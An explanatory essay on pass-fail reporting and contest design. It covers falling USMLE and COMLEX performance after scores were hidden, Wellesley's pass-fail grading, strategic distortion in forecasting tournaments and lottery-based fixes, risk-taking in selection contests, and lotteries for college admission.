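Without reported scores, both students stop once they have a safety margin of 16 to 18 points above the pass mark. The strong student's score falls much further than the other's, so results bunch together above the mark. Both students are also more likely to fail than when scores were reported. Stopping there is still reasonable, because a wider margin would take more effort than the lower risk is worth.

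Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, describes people who prepare like this as fearing failure. Others, for whom a safe margin would take too much effort, aim below the passing mark and hope for luck. With pass rates above 90 percent, most American medical students are presumably in the first group.

### Who failed after the change

The table, from USMLE's *Performance Data*, shows the percentage of first-time takers who passed Step 1. Most American medical schools award an MD, while osteopathic schools award a DO.

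| Year | US MD schools | US DO schools | Schools abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 96 | 82 |
| 2020 | 98 | 96 | 87 |
| 2021 | 96 | 94 | 82 |
| 2022 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| 2023 | 92 | 87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 91 | 86 | 73 |
| 2025 | 93 | 89 | 75 |

These figures include Canadian students with American students through 2024 and with students from abroad in 2025. Other accounts often give lower figures for MD students: 95 percent in 2021, then 91, 90, 89 and 91 percent over the next four years. Those figures are also correct but include people retaking the exam.

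Pass rates fell in every group when the exam stopped reporting scores, as the example predicts. They had already fallen between 2020 and 2021, but 2020 was unusual because the pandemic disrupted testing and fewer people took the exam. The rates for 2021 are close to those for 2019.

The pass mark rose from 194 to 196 on the day of the switch. USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022* (2021) attributes this to a routine review. The two changes coincided because the pandemic had delayed the review by a year, as USMLE (2021) had explained that June. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher mark would add about 1 percentage point to the failure rates of MD and DO students and about 3 percentage points to that of students from abroad. From 2021 to 2022, the rates actually rose by 3 percentage points for MD students, 5 for DO students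 and 8 for students from abroad. The higher mark probably explains about a third of the rise.

Students could also choose when to take the exam, so those who expected a high score had a reason to take it before the switch, and those who feared a low one had a reason to wait. USMLE noticed shifts in test dates and warned that the people tested around then may not have been typical. These timing choices could have lowered the pass rate in 2022, but they can't easily explain why it was even lower in 2023 and 2024.

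The pandemic is harder to rule out, because many of the students tested from 2022 to 2024 had taken their early courses during it. A pandemic effect should fade, and pass rates did recover slightly in 2025. But if the pandemic had left students much weaker, they should also have done worse on Step 2 CK, and first-time pass rates on that exam hardly moved. For MD students, they fell from 99 percent in 2021–22 to 98 percent in each of the next three years. This comparison is imperfect because students had more reason to study for Step 2 CK once Step 1 no longer gave a score.

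### Scores that only the examiners could see

Pass rates don't capture changes in scores above the pass mark, where the theory predicts the largest fall. Osteopathic students have their own licensing exam, COMLEX-USA, and its Level 1 also became pass-fail in 2022. The board that runs the exam still calculated scores but stopped reporting them. In *Effect of COMLEX-USA Level 1 pass/fail score reporting on student stress*, Jin and colleagues (2026) used those scores to compare first-time takers before and after the change. They standardized the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all three years.

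| Testing year | Pass rate | Average score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, scores reported | 92.2 percent | 0.23 | 1.13 | 4.42 |
| 2022–23, pass-fail | 90.6 percent | −0.10 | 0.98 | 4.13 |
| 2023–24, pass-fail | 93.0 percent | −0.11 | 0.85 | 3.83 |

The average score fell by a third of a standard deviation and stayed down, and the spread of scores shrank by a quarter in two years. If scores follow a bell curve, a student at the 90th percentile dropped from 1.68 to 0.98, while one at the 10th percentile stayed at about −1.2. Almost all the losses were therefore among students with a comfortable margin above the pass mark, as in the invented example.

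The evidence on failures is less clear. The pass rate recovered in the second year but then fell again. Campbell University's *COMLEX-USA Level 1* (2026) gives national first-time rates of 90.3 and 90.2 percent for the next two testing years, about 2 points below the rate in the last year with scores.

Jin and colleagues also used a survey that 7,309 students answered right after the exam in 2023–24. Sixty percent agreed that pass-fail reporting had reduced their stress. Seventy-five percent said it had not changed their preparation time, while 16 percent said they had spent more time preparing and 10 percent said less. Those who spent less time had the highest pass rate, at 97 percent, compared with 89 percent for those who spent more. This fits the idea that strong students could cut back the most.

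The large fall in scores is hard to reconcile with so many students reporting that their preparation was unchanged. These students had never prepared for the scored version, so they were guessing how they would have behaved, and the scores are better evidence than their guesses. The researchers work for or advise the board that owns the exam, though they reported the fall in scores plainly.

### Hidden grades at Wellesley

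Wellesley College in Massachusetts made a similar change in autumn 2014, when it began grading every course pass-fail for students in their first semester. Instructors still recorded letter grades, which Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2022) used to measure the policy's effect in *Making the (Letter) Grade*. Their method, a regression discontinuity in time, tests for a sudden jump when the policy begins and assumes that everything else changes gradually.

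First-semester grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23 percent of a standard deviation. This is roughly equivalent to each student getting a B instead of a B+ in two out of five courses. Measured in standard deviations, the drop was somewhat smaller than the drop in COMLEX scores.

Butcher and colleagues concluded that the fall in grades is consistent with students putting in less effort. They also examined two other explanations. Students moved into science and mathematics courses, where grades tend to be lower, now that a low grade could not harm them, and teaching might have got worse. Their conclusion depends on ruling out alternatives, and instructors may also have graded more strictly once the letters no longer counted. The policy was also meant to let students explore, but those who tried science courses in the first semester did not go on to take more of them.

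### When students stopped practising

For Step 1 itself, students reported studying fewer hours a day and starting fewer weeks ahead in 2022 than in some earlier years, Daniel Jurich of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which runs the exam, told Murphy in *How the switch to pass-fail scoring for USMLE Step 1 is going*. He noted that a lighter burden was one of the aims of the switch, and did not take it as a sign that students were badly prepared. Prasad (2024) also found fewer reported hours and weeks of study in *Comparison of medical students preparation for the United States*.

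By contrast, students in one joint American and Australian medical programme answered almost as many online practice questions after the change as before it. Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, counted the questions answered by 449 students, who had to pass a practice exam in early November before taking Step 1 in December or January. Students in the three years before the change answered an average of 3,733 questions, and those in the three years after it answered 3,641.

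The timing changed much more. The later students answered 26 percent more questions than the earlier ones from July to October, but 36 percent fewer in November and December. When the exam reported scores, students practised hardest in the last month. Students under pass-fail eased off once the practice exam had shown they were likely to pass.

Bertola's model can explain why. A practice exam makes a student more certain of where she stands, so a student well above the pass mark needs a smaller margin. But if she judges her position correctly, she should also become less likely to fail. In this programme, failures rose from 8 of 256 students to 14 of 193, a difference close to what chance could produce. Denton and Gray suspect that passing the practice exam made some students overconfident.

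### Where the competition moved

The number of residency places did not depend on how the exam reported results, so applicants still had to compete on some other measure. Much of the competition seems to have moved to Step 2 CK. In 2020, 78 percent of programmes considered Step 2 CK scores when choosing whom to interview. By 2026, 89 percent did, according to NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), and directors cited the score more often than any other factor, just ahead of a pass on Step 1. The exact change is uncertain because only 18 percent of directors answered the earlier survey and 13 percent the 2026 one.

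Scores on Step 2 CK rose as well. Radiology Business' *New data show radiology program directors favoring this factor when selecting residents* quotes an estimate that the whole distribution of scores had moved up by 7 points in four years, or about half a standard deviation, because students were studying harder. Among radiology applicants from American MD schools, a score of 250 had gone from above average to below average. *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2026), The Sheriff of Sodium's review of that year's results, adds that scores have moved closer together as they have risen. Luck on the day then has more effect on how applicants rank, so students may be working harder for scores that give programmes less information.

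The evidence for a research race is weaker. In *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties*, Ali, Salib and colleagues (2026) used a voluntary survey to compare successful applicants from 2023, the last group with Step 1 scores, with those from 2024, the first group without them. The number of abstracts, posters and talks did not change significantly in any specialty, and publications fell in four surgical fields. Top marks in hospital rotations became more common in four of the eight specialties with reported data. However, the comparison covers only one year after the change, and the 2023 applicants may already have been adjusting, since students had known about it since early 2020. Ali and colleagues also cite a study of neurosurgery applicants that found more research experience after the change.

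Critics feared that programmes would judge applicants by the name of their medical school. In *A Survey of Otolaryngology Residency Programs*, half of the 50 programmes that responded said they would give more weight to a school's ranking. But when 30 of them ranked their criteria, Step 2 CK rose the most in importance, while attending one of the 40 schools with the most federal research money stayed among the three least important. These answers were predictions, and directors may not want to admit to favouring famous schools.

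Nobody has measured students' total effort across these activities. The COMLEX scores suggest that students learned less basic science for the first exam, while the Step 2 CK scores suggest that they studied more for the second. Whether total effort falls depends on what programmes use in place of the lost score. Medical students can raise a Step 2 CK score by studying, but they can't change their school. If programmes relied more on school names, students might work less in medical school, but they would have more reason to compete for a place at a famous one.

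## A forecasting tournament that rewards the top few

The Good Judgment Project ran a forecasting tournament on world politics and gave the top 2 percent of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster". Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that superforecasters also received a free trip to a conference. Entrants choose what probabilities to report as well as how hard to work, and a bold report can raise their chance of finishing near the top even if it makes their forecasts less accurate. This is a form of strategic risk-taking, in which an entrant chooses a more variable result, with no gain on average, to raise the chance of passing.

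### How exaggeration wins

Forecasting tournaments often rank entrants with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A common one gives a score of

$$1 - (y - x)^2$$

where y is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects to score 0.79 by reporting 70 percent and only 0.70 by reporting 100 percent.

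Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 percent chance, and the best score wins a single prize. If they all report 70 percent, they tie, and each has a 10 percent chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them reports 100 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, because she scores 1 and the others score 0.91. Exaggerating lowers her average score but raises her chance of winning from 10 percent to 70 percent.

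Her rivals can do the same. If everyone reports 100 percent, they tie again, and a forecaster who switches to 0 percent would win alone whenever the event does not happen. In equilibrium, each forecaster chooses at random, reporting 100 percent about 71 percent of the time and 0 percent otherwise. The average report is still close to 70 percent, although nobody reports that number.

Distortion can therefore harm the average forecast less than it harms individual ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) in which a simple average of distorted forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts exist and can take advantage of honest reports.

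When forecasters disagree, the best report depends on what rivals are likely to submit. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament, built one model of the games and another of his competitors' submissions. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in one of the top five places, which earned prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this takes time forecasters could spend improving their predictions.

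### Distortion on real platforms

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated how much a forecaster could gain from such distortion. Their forecaster knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers, under the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2 percent with one distorted forecast, and 17.3 percent with two.

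These gains are probably a little too high, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best. They simulated 5,000 tournaments for each distortion, so luck could easily move a figure by half a percentage point. But they did not test every possible strategy, so larger gains may be possible.

A short tournament also reveals little about skill. An average entrant would finish in the top three about 10 percent of the time, and perfect knowledge raised an honest forecaster's chance by less than 4 percentage points.

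More questions reduce the influence of luck. In the simulations, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller after about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public site, need more than 100 predictions to qualify as superforecasters, which should discourage the best of them from gambling. Weaker forecasters may still have reason to gamble, because honest predictions on 100 questions would almost certainly leave them outside the top 2 percent.

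The scoring rule can also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Good Judgment Open multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of a question's open period during which they had a forecast in place. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks, which would close the question, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, that forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who wants the best average score should therefore report 74 percent for the first two weeks, despite believing the chance is 10 percent. This problem would exist even if the site paid everyone according to their score.

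Ranking also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The organisers of one tournament with a $50,000 prize responded to low participation by requiring each entrant to post at least three comments.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice only if it picks the winner partly at random. Without randomness, a contest has a limited number of possible outcomes, but a forecaster can report any probability from 0 to 1, so some changes to a report make no difference to who wins.

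Their solution is a lottery that gives better forecasters better odds. For a single event, each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. Once the outcome is known, the organiser scores every forecast from 0 to 1 with a proper scoring rule and adjusts each forecaster's chance:

$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\right)$$

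The chances add up to 1, and the organiser uses them to draw the winner. A forecaster can affect only her own score, so she has the best chance of winning if she maximises her average score, which she does by reporting what she believes. Her attitude to risk does not matter, because there is only one prize and she always prefers a better chance of getting it.

In the example with ten forecasters, someone who reports 100 percent while everyone else reports 70 percent has a 10.9 percent chance of winning if the event happens and a 4.9 percent chance if it does not. Her average chance is 9.1 percent, less than the 10 percent she would get from an honest report.

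A simpler lottery, with odds proportional to scores, would lead forecasters to overstate the probability of unlikely outcomes. When an unlikely outcome occurs, most people score badly, so each point would be a larger share of the total and add more to a forecaster's chance of winning.

With several events, the organiser can pick one at random and hold the lottery on that event alone. Forecasters then have the best chance of winning if they report honestly on every event, even if the events are related. More accurate forecasters always have a better chance, but the difference is small. With n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even someone who was right about everything would win a 1,000-person tournament at most 0.2 percent of the time.

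A second version holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100 percent. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly as long as they believe the events are unrelated, meaning that news about one would not change their view of another.

The lottery can need a very large number of events to identify the best forecaster. Suppose the best of ten forecasters scores 0.85 on average and the other nine score 0.80. The best forecaster has a 10.5 percent chance of winning each lottery, and each rival has a 9.9 percent chance. Over 1,000 events, the best forecaster would win 105 lotteries on average and each rival about 99, but luck typically moves each total by 9 or 10. If everyone reported honestly, ranking them by total score would give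 the best forecaster a 50-point lead, which luck would rarely overturn. The lottery therefore loses a lot of information about skill in order to encourage honest reports.

This drawback is partly unavoidable. Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty can pick the better forecaster more often.

### Choosing any gamble

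Entrants can gamble in many other contests. Fund managers can make unusual investments, and employees who want a promotion can take on risky projects. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) studies how this affects selection when entrants can choose any fair gamble.

In the model, n entrants compete for m places, which go to the m best performances. Each entrant is either strong or weak and knows only their own type. Strong entrants have a higher average performance. Entrants can choose how widely their possible performances vary, and how likely each one is, as long as their average stays the same and no performance is below zero. Someone with an average of 1 could perform at exactly 1 every time, or take a 50 percent chance of 2 and otherwise get zero, or take a 10 percent chance of 10 and otherwise get zero.

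Let P(x) be the chance that a performance of x wins a place. A performance of zero never wins, because in equilibrium nobody else has any chance of performing at exactly zero. An entrant with an average of 1 who gambles on a higher level x reaches it with probability 1/x and otherwise gets zero, so the gamble wins with probability P(x)/x.

If one level offered a better return than another, entrants would move towards it, and the extra competition would lower the chance of winning there. When competition is fierce, strong and weak entrants compete over the same range of performances, so this continues until every level in that range offers the same return. The chance of winning is then

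$$P(x) = \beta x$$

up to the level at which a win is certain, where β is a constant. Since each extra point of performance adds the same amount to the chance of winning, an entrant's overall chance is β times their average performance, whatever gamble they choose within that range. The informativeness of a pass is therefore

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{strong})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{weak})} = \frac{\text{average performance of strong entrants}}{\text{average performance of weak entrants}} = r$$

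If strong entrants perform twice as well on average, they pass exactly twice as often. Reducing the number of places makes everyone less likely to pass but leaves the ratio at 2.

When there are enough places, weak entrants do better to "concede" to the strong (Fang and Noe's term) and compete only with one another for the remaining places. A strong entrant then never loses a place to a weak one. Weak entrants start to challenge the strong when too few places are likely to remain.

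Suppose there is one place, half of potential entrants are strong, and strong entrants perform four times as well on average. With two entrants, a weak one who concedes wins 25 percent of the time, because the rival is weak half the time and two weak entrants are equally likely to win. Challenging would win only 20 percent of the time. With three entrants, challenging wins 13 percent of the time and conceding only 8 percent, so weak entrants gamble on challenging.

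### When more entrants stop helping

If weak entrants challenge and a share θ of entrants are strong, the share of winners who are strong is

$$\frac{\theta r}{\theta r + 1 - \theta}$$

The number of entrants does not appear in this formula. Once the field is large enough for weak entrants to gamble, adding more entrants does not improve the winners. It raises the chance that a strong one takes part, but it also makes weak entrants gamble more, and the two effects cancel out.

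The table compares this with two contests in which nobody can gamble. One involves no luck. In the other, luck follows a bell curve, and strong entrants are on average two standard deviations better than weak ones. In each case, half the entrants are strong and there is one place.

| Number of entrants | Chance that the winner is strong, no luck | Bell-curve luck | Chosen gambles, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
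| 2 | 75 percent | 71 percent | 75 percent |
| 3 | 88 percent | 82 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 | 97 percent | 91 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 | 99.9 percent | 97 percent | 80 percent |

Fang and Noe contrast their result with Ryvkin (2010), who found that larger fields always improve the winner's expected ability when performance is ability plus luck that entrants do not choose. This holds when luck follows a bell curve, because a better result is always stronger evidence of ability and adding entrants raises the winning result. But if luck has a heavy enough tail, the best result in a huge field is almost entirely luck, so the winner is hardly more likely to be strong than any other entrant.

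In Fang and Noe's model, adding people who are less likely to be strong makes selection worse once weak entrants are gambling. A firm may therefore do better by filling a senior post from within, even if the best candidate works elsewhere.

A contest may also be useless for finding rare talent. Suppose one person in ten is strong and r is 5. In a large field with one place, the winner is strong only 36 percent of the time, whether 100 or 10,000 people enter. An organiser that loses as much from a weak winner as it gains from a strong one would do better not to hold the contest.

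In an extension of the model, entrants choose how much effort to put into raising their average. The ratio r depends on how quickly the required effort rises with the average. If strong entrants need a quarter of the effort that weak ones need to reach a given average, r is 4 when effort rises with the square of the average, but 2 when it rises with the cube. A steeper rise holds back strong entrants more because they aim for higher averages, so the two groups end up with more similar averages.

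### When a third entrant makes selection worse

Extra entrants can do more harm if entrants have fewer ways to gamble. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000), each entrant has only two options. The safe option produces a middling result, which is better for strong entrants than for weak ones. The risky option produces either the best possible result or the worst, and strong entrants are more likely to get the best.

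Suppose half the entrants are strong, and a risk succeeds 20 percent of the time for a weak entrant and 30 percent for a strong one. With two entrants, both play safe. A weak entrant then wins 25 percent of the time, because the other entrant may also be weak, but would win only 20 percent of the time by taking a risk. The winner is strong 75 percent of the time.

With a third entrant, a weak entrant who played safe would win only about 8 percent of the time if everyone else did the same. Weak entrants now take the risk, while strong ones still play safe. The chance that the winner is strong falls to 66.5 percent, even though adding a third entrant makes it more likely that at least one is strong.

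Hvide and Kristiansen show that selection can also get worse when a larger share of the entrants are strong, because stronger competition can encourage everyone to take more risks. They prove that selection can be better with two entrants than with an unlimited number. Fang and Noe point out that results like these depend on which gambles are available. When entrants can choose any fair gamble, adding entrants of the same average quality eventually stops improving the quality of the winners, but doesn't lower it.

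### Passing people who seem unworthy

An organiser that cares only about merit may want more winning places than the number of strong entrants it expects. In one of Fang and Noe's examples, eight entrants each have an even chance of being strong, and r is 2. The organiser gains 1 for each strong winner and loses 1 for each weak winner.

| Places | Strong winners, on average | Weak winners, on average | Organiser's gain | Gain if nobody gambled |
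|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Four places would be best if nobody gambled, but with gambling the best number is six, even though the sixth goes to a weak entrant about 85 percent of the time. With six places, weak entrants have a good enough chance of winning one by beating each other that they stop challenging the strong entrants, nearly all of whom then pass.

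The extra places hardly change how strongly a pass indicates that an entrant is strong. Strong entrants pass exactly twice as often as weak ones with five places, and slightly less than twice as often with six. But a fail becomes much stronger evidence that an entrant is weak. With five places, 17 percent of strong entrants and 58 percent of weak ones fail. With six, the figures are about 1 percent and 49 percent.

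*Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2022), the published version, likens such generous rules to the "Peter principle", the idea that organisations promote people into jobs they cannot do well. Promoting these people makes selection more accurate overall here, although it is usually criticised as unmeritocratic.

The organiser can also discourage gambling by capping scores, as an exam with a maximum mark does. If the cap is no lower than the average performance of strong entrants, it reduces risk-taking without changing how often strong and weak entrants win. Drawing lots among a larger group of approved candidates can do the same.

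Fang and Noe suggest that their model may explain why fund companies seem reluctant to dismiss managers. They cite Khorana (1996), who found that companies replaced only 14 percent of managers in the bottom tenth by performance. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since a company may also keep a manager because one year's results are a poor measure of skill, or because a replacement would be expensive.

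The model probably overstates the problem for forecasting tournaments, because it assumes that contestants can gamble as much as they like without lowering their average score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely but reports 100 percent lowers her average score from 0.79 to 0.70, and no single forecast can score more than 1. A fund manager who can buy options or borrow money has a much wider choice of gambles.

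### The best result or the best person

An organiser who wants effort or a single outstanding result may still prefer a winner-take-all contest. *Choosing your own luck*, by Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, models equally able entrants who choose both their effort and any fair gamble around it. It shows that giving the whole prize budget to the winner produces at least as much effort as any other division, for all the cost curves considered.

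In the innovation contest described earlier, convex costs favoured several prizes, because a single prize made entrants vary their effort a great deal. Here entrants can vary their results without varying their effort. When costs are convex, they all choose the same effort and then gamble. As in Fang and Noe's model, expected winnings are proportional to average performance, so someone who works 1 percent harder than the others expects to win 1 percent more. With a prize budget B, equilibrium effort e\* satisfies

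$$c'(e^*) = \frac{B}{n\,e^*}$$

This condition does not depend on how the prizes are divided, so with convex costs, winner-take-all produces the same effort as the alternatives. For three entrants, a prize budget of 1 and a cost of e², effort is 0.41 with either one prize or two equal ones. Without gambling, average effort was 0.50 with one prize and 0.56 with two.

The division still affects how much results vary. In this example, the best of the three results averages 0.73 with one prize but 0.55 with two, even though everyone works equally hard.

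If costs are concave, entrants do better to vary their effort than to gamble, so the earlier result holds and a single prize is strictly best. A single prize also produces the most effort when costs switch once between convex and concave. Under convex costs, a single prize and a shared prize tie, but if gambling itself is costly, sharing the prize should produce more effort because it leads entrants to gamble less.

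The entrants in Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin's paper are equally able, so there are no abler entrants to find. Their result is therefore compatible with Fang and Noe's finding that winner-take-all contests can be a poor way to find able people. The gambles that produce an outstanding result also make the winner's ability harder to judge.

Which result matters more depends on what the organiser will do with the winner. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive. One entry, Novelty, had an ambitious design that was more likely to fail. The winner, Rocket, combined several recent innovations. A railway that can copy the winning machine benefits from risky designs even if some fail badly, but a firm hiring an engineer for the next 20 years has more to lose if the winner was merely lucky.

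### Gambling in the laboratory

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 336 students at Wuhan University that tested whether competition makes people gamble. Each student set the odds of their own score by placing 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, with an average of at most 9. The computer then drew one score for each student from those odds and awarded prizes by rank. Students did this for 20 rounds in fixed groups of two, four or six, and each was paid for one round chosen at random.

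The table shows how widely students spread their scores, measured by the average standard deviation.

| Contest | Predicted spread | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Four entrants, three winners | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two entrants, one winner | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Six entrants, three winners | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Four entrants, one winner | 10.2 | 9.2 |

Students took far more risk when one person in four won than when three in four did. They also took more risk with one winner out of four than with one out of two. Both results match the theory, although students took somewhat less risk than predicted in the most competitive contest.

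The theory also predicts more risk-taking when the cohort grows and the pass rate stays the same. With an average score of 9 and half passing, students in pairs should spread their scores evenly between 0 and 18. If everyone in a large cohort did the same, the passing score would almost always be close to 9, and anyone could gain by gambling between 0 and a score just above 9. In equilibrium, entrants in a large cohort instead bunch their scores near 0 and 18, which keeps the passing score unpredictable. Students in groups of six with three winners did bunch their scores together more than students in pairs, as predicted, but they didn't spread them more widely.

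The experiment could not show whether gambling makes selection worse, because every student had the same average to work with. It also made gambling free and easy to see, which may have encouraged it.

Evidence from investment funds suggests that people also respond to these incentives outside the laboratory. Fang and colleagues cite two studies. Kim (2019) found that funds took less risk between 2000 and 2008, as the rewards for reaching the very top of the rankings became less extreme. Kempf and colleagues (2009) found that fund managers took less risk when they worried about losing their jobs. A manager who loses her job only if she finishes near the bottom is in a contest that most people pass, so a gamble is more likely to lose her a pass than to earn her one.

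## College admission with coarse scores and lotteries

In Brazil, China, Russia, South Korea and Turkey, universities commonly admit students by their rank in a national exam. The top scorers get places at the best colleges, and the next group at the next best. Families pay for tutors and cram schools, which drill students in practice problems and test-taking strategies. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* that this drilling is unlikely to teach students much of lasting value. Governments have found it hard to stop. When South Korea ordered cram schools to close at 10 p.m., some blacked out their windows and stayed open.

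Unlike most contest organisers, the people who run a college admission exam may want to reduce effort. To do that, they could report coarser scores or draw lots among everyone above a cutoff score.

### A price list for college places

A contest with many thousands of students and many kinds of prizes is hard to solve exactly, but Olszewski and Siegel (2013), in *Large Contests*, showed that its size makes a good approximation possible. Every student faces almost the same crowd of rivals, and in a large crowd individual surprises average out. Each score therefore leads to a nearly fixed place, and students choose a score by weighing that place against the effort it takes. More able students find the effort easier, so they choose higher scores and get better places. The approximation can fail at a cut-off between very different places, where a tiny difference in score still matters a lot.

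Suppose places are worth anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and everyone agrees on their ranking. The ablest student has an ability of 1, and a student with an ability of 0.5 needs twice as much effort for the same score. In equilibrium, each small step up the list costs exactly what the student at that rank is willing to pay for it. Measured in the ablest student's effort, the price of a place worth y is

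$$p(y) = \int_0^y x(v)\,dv$$

where x(v) is the ability of the student who gets the place worth v. In this example, the best place costs 100 times the average ability of all the students. The more able the rivals, the more the winner has to pay.

### When the best student prefers a lottery

Suppose the exam authority gives everyone the same score and assigns places at random. Nobody prepares, and everyone gets a place worth 50 on average. The table shows how the most able student fares for three distributions of ability.

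| Where abilities cluster (share of students below x) | Average ability | Ablest student's effort cost | Value of place minus effort, exam | Value of place minus effort, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top (x²) | 0.67 | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| Evenly spread (x) | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Near the bottom (√x) | 0.33 | 33 | 67 | 50 |

In the first row, even the ablest student prefers the lottery, because an average place without effort is better than the best place with the effort needed to win it. Everyone else gains even more. The median student, for example, gets a place worth 50 from the exam, but the effort offsets 33 of that. In the last row, the top quarter of students are worse off under the lottery.

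The authority can also merge only some of the scores. Students in the merged range form one category and draw lots for the places they would have got as a group. Let a and b be the lowest and highest abilities in the category, y(x) the place that a student of ability x would get from the exam, and F(x) the share of students with ability below x. Krishna and colleagues show that the merger leaves nobody worse off exactly when

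$$\frac{1}{F(b)-F(a)}\int_a^b y(x)\,dF(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b y(x)\,dx$$

The left side is the average value of the places in the category. The right side is also an average, but it weights every ability level equally, however many students have it. The left side is larger when students in the category cluster towards its upper end, because more of them then compete hard for its best places.

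The most able student in the category loses the most in college quality, because she gives up its best place for an average one. If the effort she saves makes up for that, everyone else in the category gains too. Students above the category also gain, because the effort required for their places now rises from a lower starting point. Students below it are unaffected.

If students become more numerous as ability rises over some range where places differ, there is a merger that helps some students and hurts nobody. But if students become steadily rarer as ability rises, any merger of unequal places hurts somebody.

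### Estimates from Turkey

Krishna and colleagues applied the model to Turkish college applicants, who can retake the exam every year. They used data on which students chose to retake it to infer the value of college places. No data record the cost of effort directly, so they inferred it from families' choices of schools and tutoring.

They estimate that merging the bottom 52 percent of scores would leave nobody worse off, however much students value the places, as long as they all rank them in the same order. The largest merger from the bottom that hurts nobody covers about 63 percent of students. That merger would raise the average student's utility, the value of the place minus the cost of effort, by 32 percent. Students in the merged group would gain 83 percent on average, and the rest would do as well as before. These gains come from a model in which the merged students stop preparing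 and lose nothing by it.

The theory also leaves out luck and retakes. When Krishna and colleagues added both to a simulation of the larger merger, students still gained, whatever their standing before high school.

Krishna and colleagues tested the policy in a laboratory with 602 people, who chose how much to spend on "virtual study materials" to reach known admission thresholds. Merging the lower categories raised total welfare by 18.9 percent, close to the predicted 20 percent. High-ability participants should have been unaffected but lost 1.7 percent, because some of those just above the merged group chose the free lottery over a better place that was worth the effort. These participants may simply have liked the lottery. The paper cites a study of university applications in which up to half of people chose to randomise between options. Because the thresholds were fixed, the experiment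 tested how people respond to them, but not whether competition would produce them.

"Better off" here refers to students' prospects before the lottery. A student near the top of the merged group who draws a poor college may well wish afterwards that the exam had decided their place instead.

### A bar and a hat

Barry Schwartz, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, proposed a simpler system for selective American colleges in *Top Colleges Should Select Randomly From A Pool Of "Good Enough"* (2005). A college would decide which applicants are good enough to succeed there, put their names in a hat and draw the winners. Marketplace's *Admission by lottery* (2021) reports that the philosopher Michael Sandel has proposed something similar.

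Schwartz argues in *Why the best schools can't pick the best kids* that students who have to be the best choose courses where they expect easy A's and avoid ones that might correct a weakness. He argues that the college gains little from this because the uncertainty in judging excellent applicants is larger than the measurable differences between them. If 8,000 applicants are good enough for 1,600 places, choosing among them at random might produce just as good a class.

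The draw also makes clearing the bar less valuable. In this example, a student who just clears it gains a one-in-five chance of a place, rather than the certain place an ordinary contest would give. By the basic rule, the incentive to improve near the bar is a fifth as strong. In Behavioral Scientist's *Do College Admissions by Lottery*, Schwartz guesses that half of the applicants Stanford rejects would do fine there. Stanford rejects about 95 percent, so roughly half of all applicants would enter the draw, each with about a one-in-ten chance of admission.

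### A lottery that costs nothing in quality

Fang and Noe find that when applicants can gamble on their results, a lottery above a bar need not admit weaker students than a strict ranking, though it should if scores measure ability well. As in the forecasting case, once weak entrants gamble on beating strong ones, strong entrants pass r times as often as weak ones, however many pass. A college can therefore approve more applicants than it has places for without changing the share of strong applicants in the approved group. Drawing lots within the group doesn't change that share either.

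This works only if weak applicants still find it worthwhile to challenge strong ones. The table uses the earlier example of eight entrants, each with an even chance of being strong, and r = 2. The college has four places and draws lots if it approves more than four applicants.

| Applicants approved | Strong students admitted, with gambling | Strong students admitted if nobody gambled |
|---|---|---|
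| 4 | 2.67 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 3.05 |
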